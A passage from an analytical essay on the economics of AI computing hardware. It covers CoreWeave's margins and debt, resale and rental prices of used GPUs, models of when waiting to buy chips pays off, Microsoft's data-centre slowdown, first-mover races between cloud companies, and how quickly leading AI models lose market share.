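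Because CoreWeave is expanding rapidly, its results also understate the return on chips already in service. On the August call, Agrawal said that 300 of the nearly 500 megawatts added in the second quarter arrived in June, so they brought in little revenue before the quarter ended. Another $11.9 billion of equipment was still under construction. As that capacity started earning, and as prices rose, the company's adjusted operating margin rose from 5% to 10.4% in the third quarter, still below the 15.9% of a year earlier, before most of the expansion.

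CoreWeave's loss would not disappear if it stopped growing, because it would still owe interest on the chips it has. It expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion of interest in the fourth quarter. Global Data Center Hub calculates that CoreWeave's guidance implies $747–847 million of adjusted operating income, so another loss is likely.

Customers are paying for part of CoreWeave's expansion. Their advance payments rose by $2.1 billion in the third quarter, more than all of the company's operating cash flow, and Intrator expects about $9 billion in further prepayments and deposits over the following three months. This money may cost less than a loan, but CoreWeave has to earn it later by supplying computing, often from chips it hasn't installed yet.

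Shareholders also gain or lose when other investors change their view of what the company is worth. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% in October 2026, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026), when rents on its chips were near their highs. Because the company has so much debt, its share price is a poor measure of whether its chips pay for themselves.

### Fully depreciated and second-hand chips

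Lambda, a neocloud founded well before the AI boom, still runs chips that it has fully depreciated. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* reports that its technology chief, Stephen Balaban, said it was "probably the only neocloud" that could say so. He called the idea that GPUs last only three or five years "completely false". Lambda depreciates its servers over five years, so these chips must have worked for at least that long.

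This is good evidence that old chips can keep working and still have customers, but weaker evidence about returns, because Balaban did not say how many such chips Lambda has or what they earned. MBI Deep Dives also doubts that the sellers of computing foresaw the demand behind today's rents. It argues that old GPUs would rent for much less without coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

Resale prices look far worse than rents. The used A100 in *DumpsterCluster* sold for $1,900. Zeoli puts current A100 rents at $1.02–1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running one at about $0.40. At the middle of that range and 70% utilisation, an installed A100 earns about $4,500 a year after running costs, so the resale price equals only about five months of net rent.

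A loose used A100 is worth less than an installed one because it still needs a server, power, cooling, a network and a customer, and in 2026 most of these were scarcer than the card. A buyer also can't easily tell how heavily the last owner used it. MBI Deep Dives cites fleet data from the firm Aravolta in which depreciation rates for identical GPUs varied by 30–45% between customers.

Owners have little reason to sell an installed rack while its rent exceeds its running costs, and CoreWeave's loans forbid it. Resale prices matter most to owners who have to leave the business. They also rarely affect company accounts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It found that none of the AI infrastructure companies it follows values its equipment at second-hand prices. Car rental companies, by contrast, revise their depreciation every quarter as used-car prices change. Hertz took a $245 million charge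 in late 2023 after the resale value of its electric cars fell.

### Buyers who did badly

Some of the biggest losses fell on companies that rented chips early rather than on those that bought them. Suppose a startup agreed in October 2023 to rent an H100 for three years at $4 an hour but needed it for only one year. If it then sublet the chip on one-year contracts, first at $2.00 an hour and then at $1.70, it would have lost about $35,800 over the last two years, assuming 8,322 hours of use a year. That is nearly the $40,000 price of the chip with its server. The owner would have recovered the $40,000 in 16 months and collected a total of about $89,400 after running costs by the end of the three years.

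Cheah judges these startups less harshly because many had already trained their model and raised money on it by the time the chips sat idle. Startups that changed their plans before the chips arrived got neither benefit from them.

People who bought H100s near the end of 2024 did worse than those who bought a year earlier. Cheah advised against buying then and put the full cost of an H100 at about $50,000. If customers rented the chip every hour and the rent halved over five years, the owner of a new one needed a starting rent of $2.85 an hour to match the stock market and would lose money if it started below $1.65.

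The advice was sound for owners who rented out their chips on contract. An H100 bought for $50,000 in October 2024 and rented out on one-year contracts had brought in about $23,800 by September 2026, less than half its cost. At April's contract price of $2.40 an hour, it would pay for itself around May 2028. Its owner would have done worse without a shortage that almost nobody predicted in 2024.

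Idle chips reduced owners' returns in every year, and small clusters were especially hard to rent out during the glut of 2024. In 2026, owners could find customers for spare capacity much more easily. MBI Deep Dives reports that xAI sold Anthropic and Google computing capacity that it could not use itself.

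## When it pays to wait before buying

A buyer who waits a year can get the same computing for about a third less but gives up a year of use. For people who bought H100s in 2023 and 2024, a year's rent was worth more than the saving from waiting. For purchases in late 2025, the two were about equal.

### One large computation

The simplest case is a single job that someone wants to finish as soon as possible. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates when waiting to buy a faster computer would finish the job sooner, assuming that the speed a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months.

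Suppose a job takes T months on a computer bought today, and speed doubles every D months. Someone who waits w months before buying will finish after:

finish time = w + T × 2^(−w/D)

Each month of waiting adds a month to the first term and shortens the second. The finish time is lowest where its derivative is zero:

1 − T × (ln 2 ÷ D) × 2^(−w/D) = 0

w = (D ÷ ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2 ÷ D)

Waiting to buy makes a computing job finish sooner only if the job would take longer than D ÷ ln 2 on today's computers, where D is the time it takes computer speed to double. If speed doubles every 18 months, that threshold is 26 months. A job longer than that finishes soonest if it starts once computers are fast enough to complete it in 26 months.

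| Time on today's computer | Best wait | Total time to finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 months | none | unchanged | none |
| 41 months | 12 months | 38 months | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | 66 months | 54 months |

The threshold D ÷ ln 2 equals 1 ÷ g, where g is the rate at which computing gets cheaper. For AI chips, g is 0.40, so the threshold is 2.5 years. Large training runs take around three months, so nobody would finish one sooner by waiting for better chips. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the calculation under the heading "When not to compute" and warns that Moore's law, the trend it relies on, will eventually fail. Slower progress would make waiting even less useful.

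### The longest training run

Researchers at Epoch AI asked a related question about a developer with a fixed budget and a deadline. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, assume that the developer buys chips at time S and trains a model on them until the deadline T. If H(S) is the price-performance of chips on sale at time S, each dollar buys this much computing by the deadline:

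H(S) × (T − S)

When a run has a fixed end date, starting later means better chips but less time to use them. If price-performance grows at a steady rate g, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ g. A past estimate of g was 0.281 per year, which gives 3.6 years. A developer who starts more than 3.6 years before the end date gets less computing for the same money.

This result assumes a fixed deadline, a fixed budget, unchanging software, and smooth, predictable progress. It also assumes that the developer buys its chips instead of renting them and never adds newer ones during the run. Sevilla and colleagues then let some of these conditions change. They estimated that better software raised the value of each unit of computing at a rate of 0.541 a year, and that budgets grew at a rate of 1.03 a year.

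| What improves during the wait | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| Chips | 3.6 years |
| Chips and software | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 9.1 months |
| Chips, software and budget, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |
| Chips, software and budget, with no chips added | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to wait only if the developer can't add chips later. If it can, and software stays the same, the limit returns to 3.6 years. Renting gives a developer more reason to wait, because it can hold off until close to the deadline and then rent many more chips for a short time.

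Epoch AI has since updated the limit that better chips and software place on training time to 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time for leading language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit in about May 2027.

Improving software is the main reason for shorter training runs. It is a reason to delay a run but not a chip purchase, because a chip bought today can run next year's software. Only better hardware gives a buyer a reason to wait, so the relevant limit is 3.6 years, or 2.5 years if g is 0.40.

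Developers don't seem to plan their training runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, written in a 2023 research programme for Harvard students and Epoch AI staff, examined 95 past runs. The longest took six months. On average, the runs used a GPU model that had been out for two and a half years and gave about half as much computing per dollar as the best available.

According to the study, this is partly because new chips arrive only every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks rarely gets a developer a better one. Developers also keep their chips after a run and reuse them. In a comment on the study, a researcher from Epoch AI agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from longer training against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

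### Waiting a year for a cheaper chip

A chip's owner can use it for many jobs over several years, so the relevant cost of waiting is the income the chip would have earned. If a chip costs p today, the same computing costs p × e^(−g) in a year. The buyer also earns a return of r on the money in the meantime. In today's money, waiting a year saves:

p × (1 − e^(−(g + r)))

With g at 0.40 and r at 0.10, waiting a year saves 39% of the price, or $15,700 on a $40,000 chip. After that year, the early buyer and the one who waited own the same amount of computing and can charge the same rent for it. Ignoring wear and differences in running costs, waiting therefore pays only if the first year's net rent is worth less than the saving.

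In a competitive market where everyone predicts prices correctly, the net rent a buyer gives up by waiting equals the saving from buying later, so buyers gain nothing by waiting. Actual rents were often higher than that. The next table uses the purchases from the previous section, discounts the first year's net rent at 10%, and assumes that the cost of computing falls by a third in a year.

| Purchase | Price | Saving from waiting a year | First-year net rent | Gain from buying at once |
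|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2023, spot rents | $40,000 | $15,700 | $28,200 | +$12,500 |
| H100, October 2023, one-year contract | $40,000 | $15,700 | $20,300 | +$4,600 |
| H100, July 2024, spot rents | $40,000 | $15,700 | $18,900 | +$3,200 |
| H100, October 2025, spot rents | $36,000 | $14,200 | $13,000 | −$1,200 |
| B200, October 2025, spot rents | $50,000 | $19,700 | $19,000 | −$700 |

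The 2023 buyer was right not to wait. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, and at that rate waiting a year saved about $5,900 but cost $28,200 in rent at spot prices. Even if costs had halved in a year, waiting would have saved $21,900, which is still less than the rent.

Waiting two years, until October 2025, would have been even worse. The chip's net rent over its first two years was worth $43,800 at the time of purchase, which was more than its price, so the early buyer would have come out ahead even if chips had been free by then.

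The losses from buying immediately in 2025 are too small to mean much, since slightly higher utilisation would turn them into gains. They also depend on the buyer being able to get cheaper chips a year later and use them right away, but Nvidia had only begun to ship Rubin by then.

The saving from waiting also depends heavily on when new chips launch. If costs fall by 55% at a launch every two years instead of steadily, a buyer who waits three months for a launch saves $22,500 on a $40,000 chip and loses only $7,400 in rent, at the 2023 buyer's average spot rent. But if the new chips take another six months to arrive, the lost rent grows to $22,200, almost as much as the saving. Just after a launch, waiting a year saves only the return on the unspent money, about $3,800.

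### The option to wait

These calculations treat future rents as known. When rents are uncertain, a buyer who waits can see how the market develops and then decide not to buy. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains why waiting can therefore be better even when buying now would be profitable.

In Pindyck's example, a factory costs $800 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for $100 now. From next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building the factory now is worth $300 after subtracting its cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

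Waiting is worth the extra $86 only if the owner can't get the money back after building and the opportunity is still there next year. AI chips largely meet the first condition. Pindyck lists computers among the goods that resell for far less than they cost even when new, and the used A100 market shows how large that gap can be. Selling the factory's output in advance at a fixed price would remove the risk, but the factory would still be worth $300 if built now, so waiting would still be better.

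The same reasoning applies to a chip. Suppose it costs $40,000 and earns $20,000 of net rent in its first year. A year from now, equivalent computing will cost $26,800. The chip's remaining rent will then be worth $40,000 if the shortage continues or $13,600 if there is a glut, each with a 50% chance. The table gives the buyer's gain or loss, discounted to today at 10%.

| Plan | If the shortage continues | If there is a glut | Average |
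|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | +$14,500 | −$9,500 | +$2,500 |
| Buy in a year, whatever happens | +$12,000 | −$12,000 | $0 |
| Wait, then buy only in a shortage | +$12,000 | $0 | +$6,000 |

Buying now makes money on average and beats a firm plan to buy next year, but waiting to see is better still because the buyer can avoid a purchase that would lose money. The option to wait raises the amount a chip must earn in its first year to justify buying now from $17,200 to $23,800. The October 2023 buyer earned more than this at spot rents ($29,600) but less on a one-year contract (about $21,300).

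*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) solved the general case, in which the value of an investment changes continuously and unpredictably. The investor should wait until the value reaches a certain multiple of the cost, which can be as high as two under reasonable assumptions.

For AI chips it should be lower. If the value of the future rents and the cost of a chip both tend to fall at rate g, and only the value is uncertain, their model gives:

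multiple = ε ÷ (ε − 1), where ε = ½ + √(¼ + 2(r + g) ÷ σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the value of the rents. With a 10% cost of capital, the results are:

| Uncertainty (σ) | Asset that does not become obsolete (g = 0) | AI chip (g = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.40 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 1.93 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 3.52 | 1.81 |

A chip earns much of its lifetime income in the first year or two, so a buyer who waits gives up a large share of it. Rules of thumb from long-lived assets such as factories therefore overstate the case for waiting. Even so, under moderate uncertainty, a buyer should buy only if the expected rents are worth about a third more than the chip costs. By September 2026, an H100 bought in October 2023 had earned 1.37 times its price in discounted spot rent, though its buyer could not have known that in advance.

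### Rivals, queues and building times

*Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) finds that the option to wait is worth less, and can be worth nothing, when a company gains by investing before its rivals. A cloud company is in this position if it expects customers to stay with whoever serves them first. If each company also gains or loses from what others build, more uncertainty can make companies invest sooner.

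Waiting is also worth less if chips become more expensive or arrive late in a shortage. In the two-outcome example, the buyer who waits can get equivalent computing for $26,800 even then. If suppliers raised that price to $35,000, the option to wait would be worth $2,300 instead of $6,000. If the buyer instead had to queue for a year, the option would be worth about $3,700 if the shortage lasted, and nothing if rents returned to normal before the chips arrived.

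Long building times have a similar effect. Someone who waits for good news and then spends two years building may miss the high rents that justified the project. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) finds that uncertainty discourages investment when building is quick. When building takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment and only a large amount discourages it.

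Owners can avoid part of this problem by starting the site first and buying the chips later. The building and grid connection take the longest to get, cost much less than the servers and lose value more slowly. A long rental contract gives owners less reason to wait, because it protects them from most of the effect of a glut.

### Microsoft's slowdown

Microsoft was expanding faster than any other cloud company until it slowed down. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the decision to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who joined the interview, said that Microsoft had given up many planned leases from the second half of 2024, and that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle had taken over some of the sites. SemiAnalysis had expected Microsoft to have 12–13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but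 lowered its forecast to about 9.5 after the slowdown.

Nadella preferred to add some capacity with each generation of chips, so that after five years Microsoft would own a mix. One reason was that Nvidia launched new chips quickly, and he did not want to be "stuck for four or five years of depreciation on one generation". Later chips would also need different power and cooling, so a building designed for one generation might suit the next badly.

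Nadella had other reasons that had little to do with obsolescence. Microsoft did not want most of its business to depend on OpenAI, which he expected to build its own capacity eventually. Microsoft also needed data centres in more countries, partly because some laws restrict where companies can process data. CRN reports that Nadella told investors in October 2025 that each time Microsoft turned down business that was too concentrated, he felt better the next day.

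Demand soon exceeded what Microsoft had built. In October 2025, its executives expected the shortage to last until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY’26 earnings*). By April, they expected it to last through 2026 (Futurum Group, *Microsoft Q3 FY 2026 Earnings Show Cloud Growth, With Capacity Still Tight*). In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Microsoft was supplying chips to its own Copilot assistant before customers of its Azure cloud business.

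According to 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*, Microsoft restricted new cloud subscriptions in important American and European markets, and some customers who couldn't get more capacity in the regions they needed signed with competitors.

Microsoft made up part of its capacity shortage by renting from neoclouds. Around the time of the interview, it announced deals with IREN, Nebius and Lambda. Nadella said he was happy to rent buildings or GPUs wherever Microsoft lacked capacity. Microsoft won't own the rented chips when the contracts end, but the neoclouds will want to be paid for taking the risk that the chips lose value.

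Renting did not guarantee prompt delivery either. On Microsoft's October 2026 earnings call (*Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026), Amy Hood said that some third-party capacity had arrived late and that some GPU rental contracts had slipped to the first half of 2027. ServerNews' *У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) reports that the delays led Microsoft to cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion.

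Microsoft may have caused some of the delays. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Microsoft asked IREN for better networking equipment, which pushed the start of some capacity to January or February. Bloomberg and CNBC also reported that Microsoft was reviewing its neocloud suppliers and might stop using some. Microsoft did not confirm this.

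By then, Microsoft had returned to making large commitments of its own. According to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026), it signed more than $130 billion of new data centre leases in the second quarter of 2026, and its leases that had not yet started totalled $329.1 billion, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier. Microsoft plans to go from about 12 gigawatts of capacity to more than 38 by 2032, according to a Reuters report cited in Insider Monkey's *Microsoft (MSFT) Reportedly Plans a Vast Data Center Expansion* (2026).

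The slowdown cost Microsoft sales, but its effect on profit is less clear. In the third quarter of 2026, Azure's revenue grew 48%, Microsoft's operating income grew 21%, and the company had $18.6 billion of cash left after capital spending. Microsoft also raised the throughput of its Copilot workloads by more than 50% in one quarter using machines it already had. Most of the GPUs it was installing were GB300s, which do more work per dollar than the GB200s it might otherwise have bought.

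Nadella had good reason to spread purchases over several chip generations, but Microsoft seems to have badly underestimated demand. It could have kept more of the sites and delayed only the chips, although he worried that the buildings would not suit later racks. In October 2026 Nadella still did not want to depend on a few very large customers. He said Microsoft might sell them capacity at the right price, and otherwise "we will be patient" in building a broader business.

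### Prices for later delivery

In mid-2026 John Arnold, a former energy trader who sits on Meta's board, said that computing was "backwardated", a traders' term for a good that costs more now than for later delivery. MBI Deep Dives explains that buyers pay extra for computing now because chips and power are scarce, and expect more supply and better chips to bring prices down.

Lower prices for later delivery hurt early buyers only if today's rents don't make up for the drop. In the earlier user-cost example, rents fell by a third a year and buyers still earned a normal return.

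Contract discounts give a rough idea of how far the market expects rents to fall. If rents drop steadily by a third over a year, the year's average rent is 18% below the rent on the first day. In November 2026, Sarı's median asking price for an H100 reserved in advance was 17% below the on-demand price. If those reservations typically last a year, the discount is about what a normal pace of obsolescence would produce. But providers probably give part of the discount in return for guaranteed use, so the market may expect a smaller fall.

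MBI Deep Dives replies to Arnold that falling rents are mainly a risk for companies that rent out chips. A company that uses its own chips, as Meta does, cares about what the computing is worth to its business. Commodity traders call the benefit of having a commodity on hand its convenience yield. For a company competing with rivals, that benefit may far exceed the savings from buying later.

A company that waits a year to buy a $50,000 B200 saves $19,700 plus the cost of running the chip for that year. If the company can install the chip immediately and use it 95% of the time, buying now is better when an hour of the chip's time is worth more than about $3.10 to it during that year. In early December 2026, the spot rent was $8.92 an hour, nearly three times as much.

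Few companies can install a chip immediately, though. A company whose chips start working 18 months after it orders them misses today's rental prices and earns whatever the market pays in 2028. MBI Deep Dives points out that power, land and chip allocations can take years to get, so a company that waits for prices to fall will also join the queue later. It could avoid much of that delay, without committing to today's generation of chips, by securing the site now and choosing the chip close to opening.

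## What early buyers gain besides rental income

In 2026, late entrants mostly couldn't buy cheaper chips and then compete for the same customers on equal terms, because power and chips were hard to get at short notice. This weakens the case against buying early, which assumes that they could. The other advantages of buying early look weaker, because a leading AI model loses most of its market share within a year, developers with far smaller budgets trail the leaders by only months, and customers who can easily switch models do so quickly.

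### Sources of first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit a company earns because it entered a market early. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, surveyed the research and named three sources of it:

| Source of advantage | Equivalent in AI computing |
|---|---|
| Technological leadership, from experience or from winning a research race | Better models, and engineers who know how to run large clusters |
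| Scarce assets that rivals then can't get | Sites, grid connections and chip deliveries |
| Customers' costs of switching | Long contracts, and software built around one supplier |

They also listed four drawbacks. Followers can copy without paying for the original research and can wait to see which technology and products succeed. A new technology can give them a way into the market, and early companies may be slow to adapt to it. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* adds higher start-up costs and obsolescence, which earlier researchers had largely dismissed.

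Lieberman's later encyclopedia entry, *First mover advantage*, adds network effects as a fourth source, since customers may prefer the product that others already use. Lieberman also warns that acquiring scarce resources first seldom gives a large advantage, and that a technological lead is hard to keep when technology changes quickly. Success stories can also mislead, because pioneers that failed often drop out of the records, and a pioneer that succeeded may simply have been a better company.

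### Racing to invest while costs fall

Even a real first-mover advantage may leave nobody richer, because rivals compete to be first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models companies deciding when to adopt a new technology as the cost of adopting it falls. The first company to adopt earns more until a rival follows. With two companies, the threat of a rival adopting first brings the first adoption forward until both earn the same.

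Suppose two cloud companies can each build an AI service. Building it costs $100 billion today, and that cost falls by a third each year (g = 0.40). The cost of capital is 10%. A company earns $20 billion a year while it is the only one with the service, and each earns $10 billion a year once both have it. For simplicity, these profits last forever and the equipment never needs replacing.

The second company invests when the saving from waiting any longer no longer exceeds the profit it gives up:

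cost = $10 billion ÷ (0.10 + 0.40) = $20 billion, in year 4.0

This is the user-cost formula again. If the first company had no fear of being overtaken, it would wait until the cost reached $20 billion ÷ 0.50 = $40 billion, in year 2.3. But its rival would then rather invest slightly earlier and take its place, so each tries to get ahead of the other. The race stops at the time t when the extra income from going first only just pays for the extra cost:

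20 × (e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.1 × 4.0)) ÷ 0.1 = 100 × (e^(−0.5t) − e^(−0.5 × 4.0))

The solution is about one year. In the table, the second company invests $20 billion in year 4.0 in both cases, and profits are in today's money after subtracting the investment.

| | First company invests | Cost it pays | First company's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | Year 2.3 | $40bn | $60.4bn | $53.5bn |
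| Race | Year 1.0 | $67bn | $53.5bn | $53.5bn |

The race uses up the whole $6.9 billion advantage of going first. The early company pays more than three times as much as the late one and ends up no better or worse off.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that both companies may instead wait if the gain from going first is small. Suppose each already earns $6 billion a year from an older service and loses that income once its rival launches, a set-up similar to one in Steg's *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015). If both launch together in year 6.3, each makes $77 billion. A company that launches first can make at most $74.6 billion, so neither has reason to. They could still end up racing, which would leave each with only $59 billion.

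With more companies, the outcome depends on how they compete. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) shows that several companies may invest at the same moment. In one example, a lone investor earns 440 a year and three investors earn 150 each. The first two invest together if a pair would earn at least about 280 each. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could therefore all raise their spending at once without any of them merely copying the others.

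Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, describe a harsher case in which two companies compete purely on price, one of them makes every upgrade, and the race to upgrade first uses up all its profit. Such price competition seems unlikely while computing is scarce, because a cloud company with no spare capacity gains nothing by cutting its prices.

All these models assume that companies know how large the prize is. Buyers of H100s in 2023 made most of their gains from a shortage that few had predicted, so companies had not already competed those gains away.

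### Places in the queue for power and chips

Cahn describes a similar race in an earlier essay, Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*. He asks how fast a company would build if it were the only one in AI and knew that AI would be as important as the internet. He thinks it would build slowly: it would collect some revenue, see how well liquid cooling worked, and avoid committing to several years of building while chips and models were still changing.

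Cahn argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google can't do this because each has a large cloud business to defend. When one raises its spending, the others have reason to follow, and shortages of land, power and labour make them hurry. Overbuilding may then be a rational defence, since only companies that could survive large write-offs can afford to take part. Cahn expects start-ups to benefit, because the cloud companies bear most of the risk and competition between them should lower prices.

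The essay explains why companies build faster than they would without competitors, but it overstates how desperate smaller companies are. It describes them as believing that they must act now or never get another chance, but IREN, Nebius and Lambda secured enough power and chips to rent capacity to Microsoft. The large companies don't always match each other's pace either, as Microsoft's slowdown showed.

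A place in the queue can be worth a lot during a shortage. If the B200's early December rent of $8.92 an hour lasted a year and customers paid for 70% of the hours, a $50,000 chip would earn about $47,000 after running costs, in today's money. That is about $27,000 more than the buyer would save by waiting a year. If the rent averaged half as much, that difference would shrink to about $1,400.

The shortage was already visible in June, when Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. But much of the gain may go to whoever owns the site or grid connection, so this advantage is a stronger reason to secure sites early than to buy chips early.

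Late entrants can avoid the queue by renting, as Anthropic did, but they pay more for capacity at short notice. The higher price is a fair measure of what early access was worth, and it went to chip owners with spare capacity.

### Better models sooner

More computing helps a developer build better models. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effect of training compute from the effects of progress shared by the whole field and of each developer's skill.

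Ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, if nothing else changed. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress had the same effect as only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The results come from a single test and end in March 2025, but they support the view that a developer needs a great deal of compute to lead.

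The lead doesn't last long. Zhang and colleagues followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from February 2024 to October 2026. They treated each release as a separate product because its weights never change after release, so any loss of market share must come from changes outside the model, mostly the arrival of better models.

They start the clock four weeks after a model appears, once customers have had time to try it. The typical leading model loses half its share of marketplace revenue in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. The speed depends on what customers use it for:

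| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time for a leading model to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Legal | 1% | 22 weeks |
| Translation | 1% | no measurable loss |

To find out why models lose share, Zhang and colleagues looked at older models whose prices had not changed. They assumed that the appeal of these models had not changed either, so their falling share measured how much competitors had gained. Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that a leading model lost in its first year. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, and price changes had almost no effect.

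The evidence that rivals cause a model's loss of share is good but indirect. A model's share fell by about 23% in the four weeks after a comparable rival release and by about 21% in the rare months without one, so the timing of releases proves little. The result also depends on which older models serve as the benchmark. Rivals account for 76–90% of the loss if the minimum age for those models is set between 12 and 45 weeks, but only 53% if it is set at a year.

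A developer can also end its own model's lead abruptly by releasing a successor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% of paid revenue on the marketplace in early 2025. It lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release, although comparable models that rivals released in the same weeks may have contributed.

A developer's general ability to make good models fades much more slowly than any one model. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, its lead shrinks by 39–50% a year, and the extra revenue carries over to its later models. But it has to keep releasing them. In the same study's formula, a version's share falls each year at this rate:

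sensitivity to quality × (1 − the version's own share) × yearly improvement at the frontier

For a typical leading model, this gives 2.74 × 0.98 × 1.03 = 2.8, a loss of about 94% a year. If a developer with 27% of the market stopped releasing models, it would lose about 87% of its share in a year.

A model therefore has to earn money quickly. The study estimates that with a 60% margin, a model's annualized revenue one month after launch must be about three times its development cost. For a $1 billion training run, that is about $3 billion. Early chips help a developer train one model sooner, and the developer can reuse them for the next. But keeping a lead depends on having enough computing each year, and a company that bought its first chips late can also do that if it can get enough chips.

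### How far followers trail

Cheaper computing helps both leaders and followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and software. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, while the performance effect lets developers who could already reach it get better performance on the same budget. A developer that keeps outspending its rivals can therefore stay ahead, even as its past achievements become cheap to copy.

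The length of the lead depends on how much more the leader spends and how fast efficiency improves:

lead in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If each year hardware gives 1.49 times as much computing per dollar and software makes that computing three times as useful, efficiency grows about 4.5-fold a year. A developer that spends ten times as much as its rival would then lead by about 18 months.

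Actual leads seem to be shorter. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the gap was no longer narrowing.

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for four models. The computing estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

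| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (trillion trillion operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, with about an eleventh of the training compute. If software improved threefold a year, it would take more than two years to make up for an eleven-fold difference in compute, so followers must also have other help. They can read published research, train on the answers of leading models and avoid the leaders' failed experiments. Lieberman and Montgomery listed free benefits like these among the drawbacks of going first.

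Other tests show a longer delay:

| Source | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), citing the UK's AI Safety Institute | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
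| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can train their models on public questions. Benchmarks with a maximum score can also hide a gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that once the leader nears the maximum, the follower's score catches up even if the leader is still pulling ahead on harder work. Open weights are also an imperfect sign of low spending, because some large companies release open models and some small ones keep theirs closed.

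A developer that falls a few months behind still loses many customers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model four months behind the frontier would attract about 40% as much use as a leading one at the same price, and a model seven months behind about 20%. Early access to computing can therefore be very valuable to a developer that immediately uses it to build a better model, but it is worth much less if doing so takes another half-year.

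### Customers, contracts and lock-in

Early companies might keep their customers even after rivals catch up. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2025), a draft paper from October 2025, argues that accounting rules help them do it. The argument has four steps:

1. Cloud companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years, although the draft gives chips a life of only one to three. This makes their reported profits look higher and helps them raise money cheaply.
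2. They use this room to supply cheap computing to the developers they work with, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.
3. The developers charge businesses low prices, and the businesses build the models into their work.
4. By the time the accounts show the true cost of the chips, leaving would mean months of engineering, new security checks and staff retraining.

Kshirsagar and Chen call the accounting benefit a "capital subsidy" and estimate that it is worth $25 billion a year to the whole industry, compared with depreciating computing hardware over three years.

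The first step is weak because depreciating chips over a longer useful life brings in no cash. It can pay for low prices only if investors misread the accounts and supply money too cheaply. The claim that chips have short lives also relies partly on the anonymous remark attributed to a Google architect, which the replacement records contradict. A plan to keep prices low should also have produced thin margins, but Anthropic's estimated gross margin on inference rose above 70% in early 2026.

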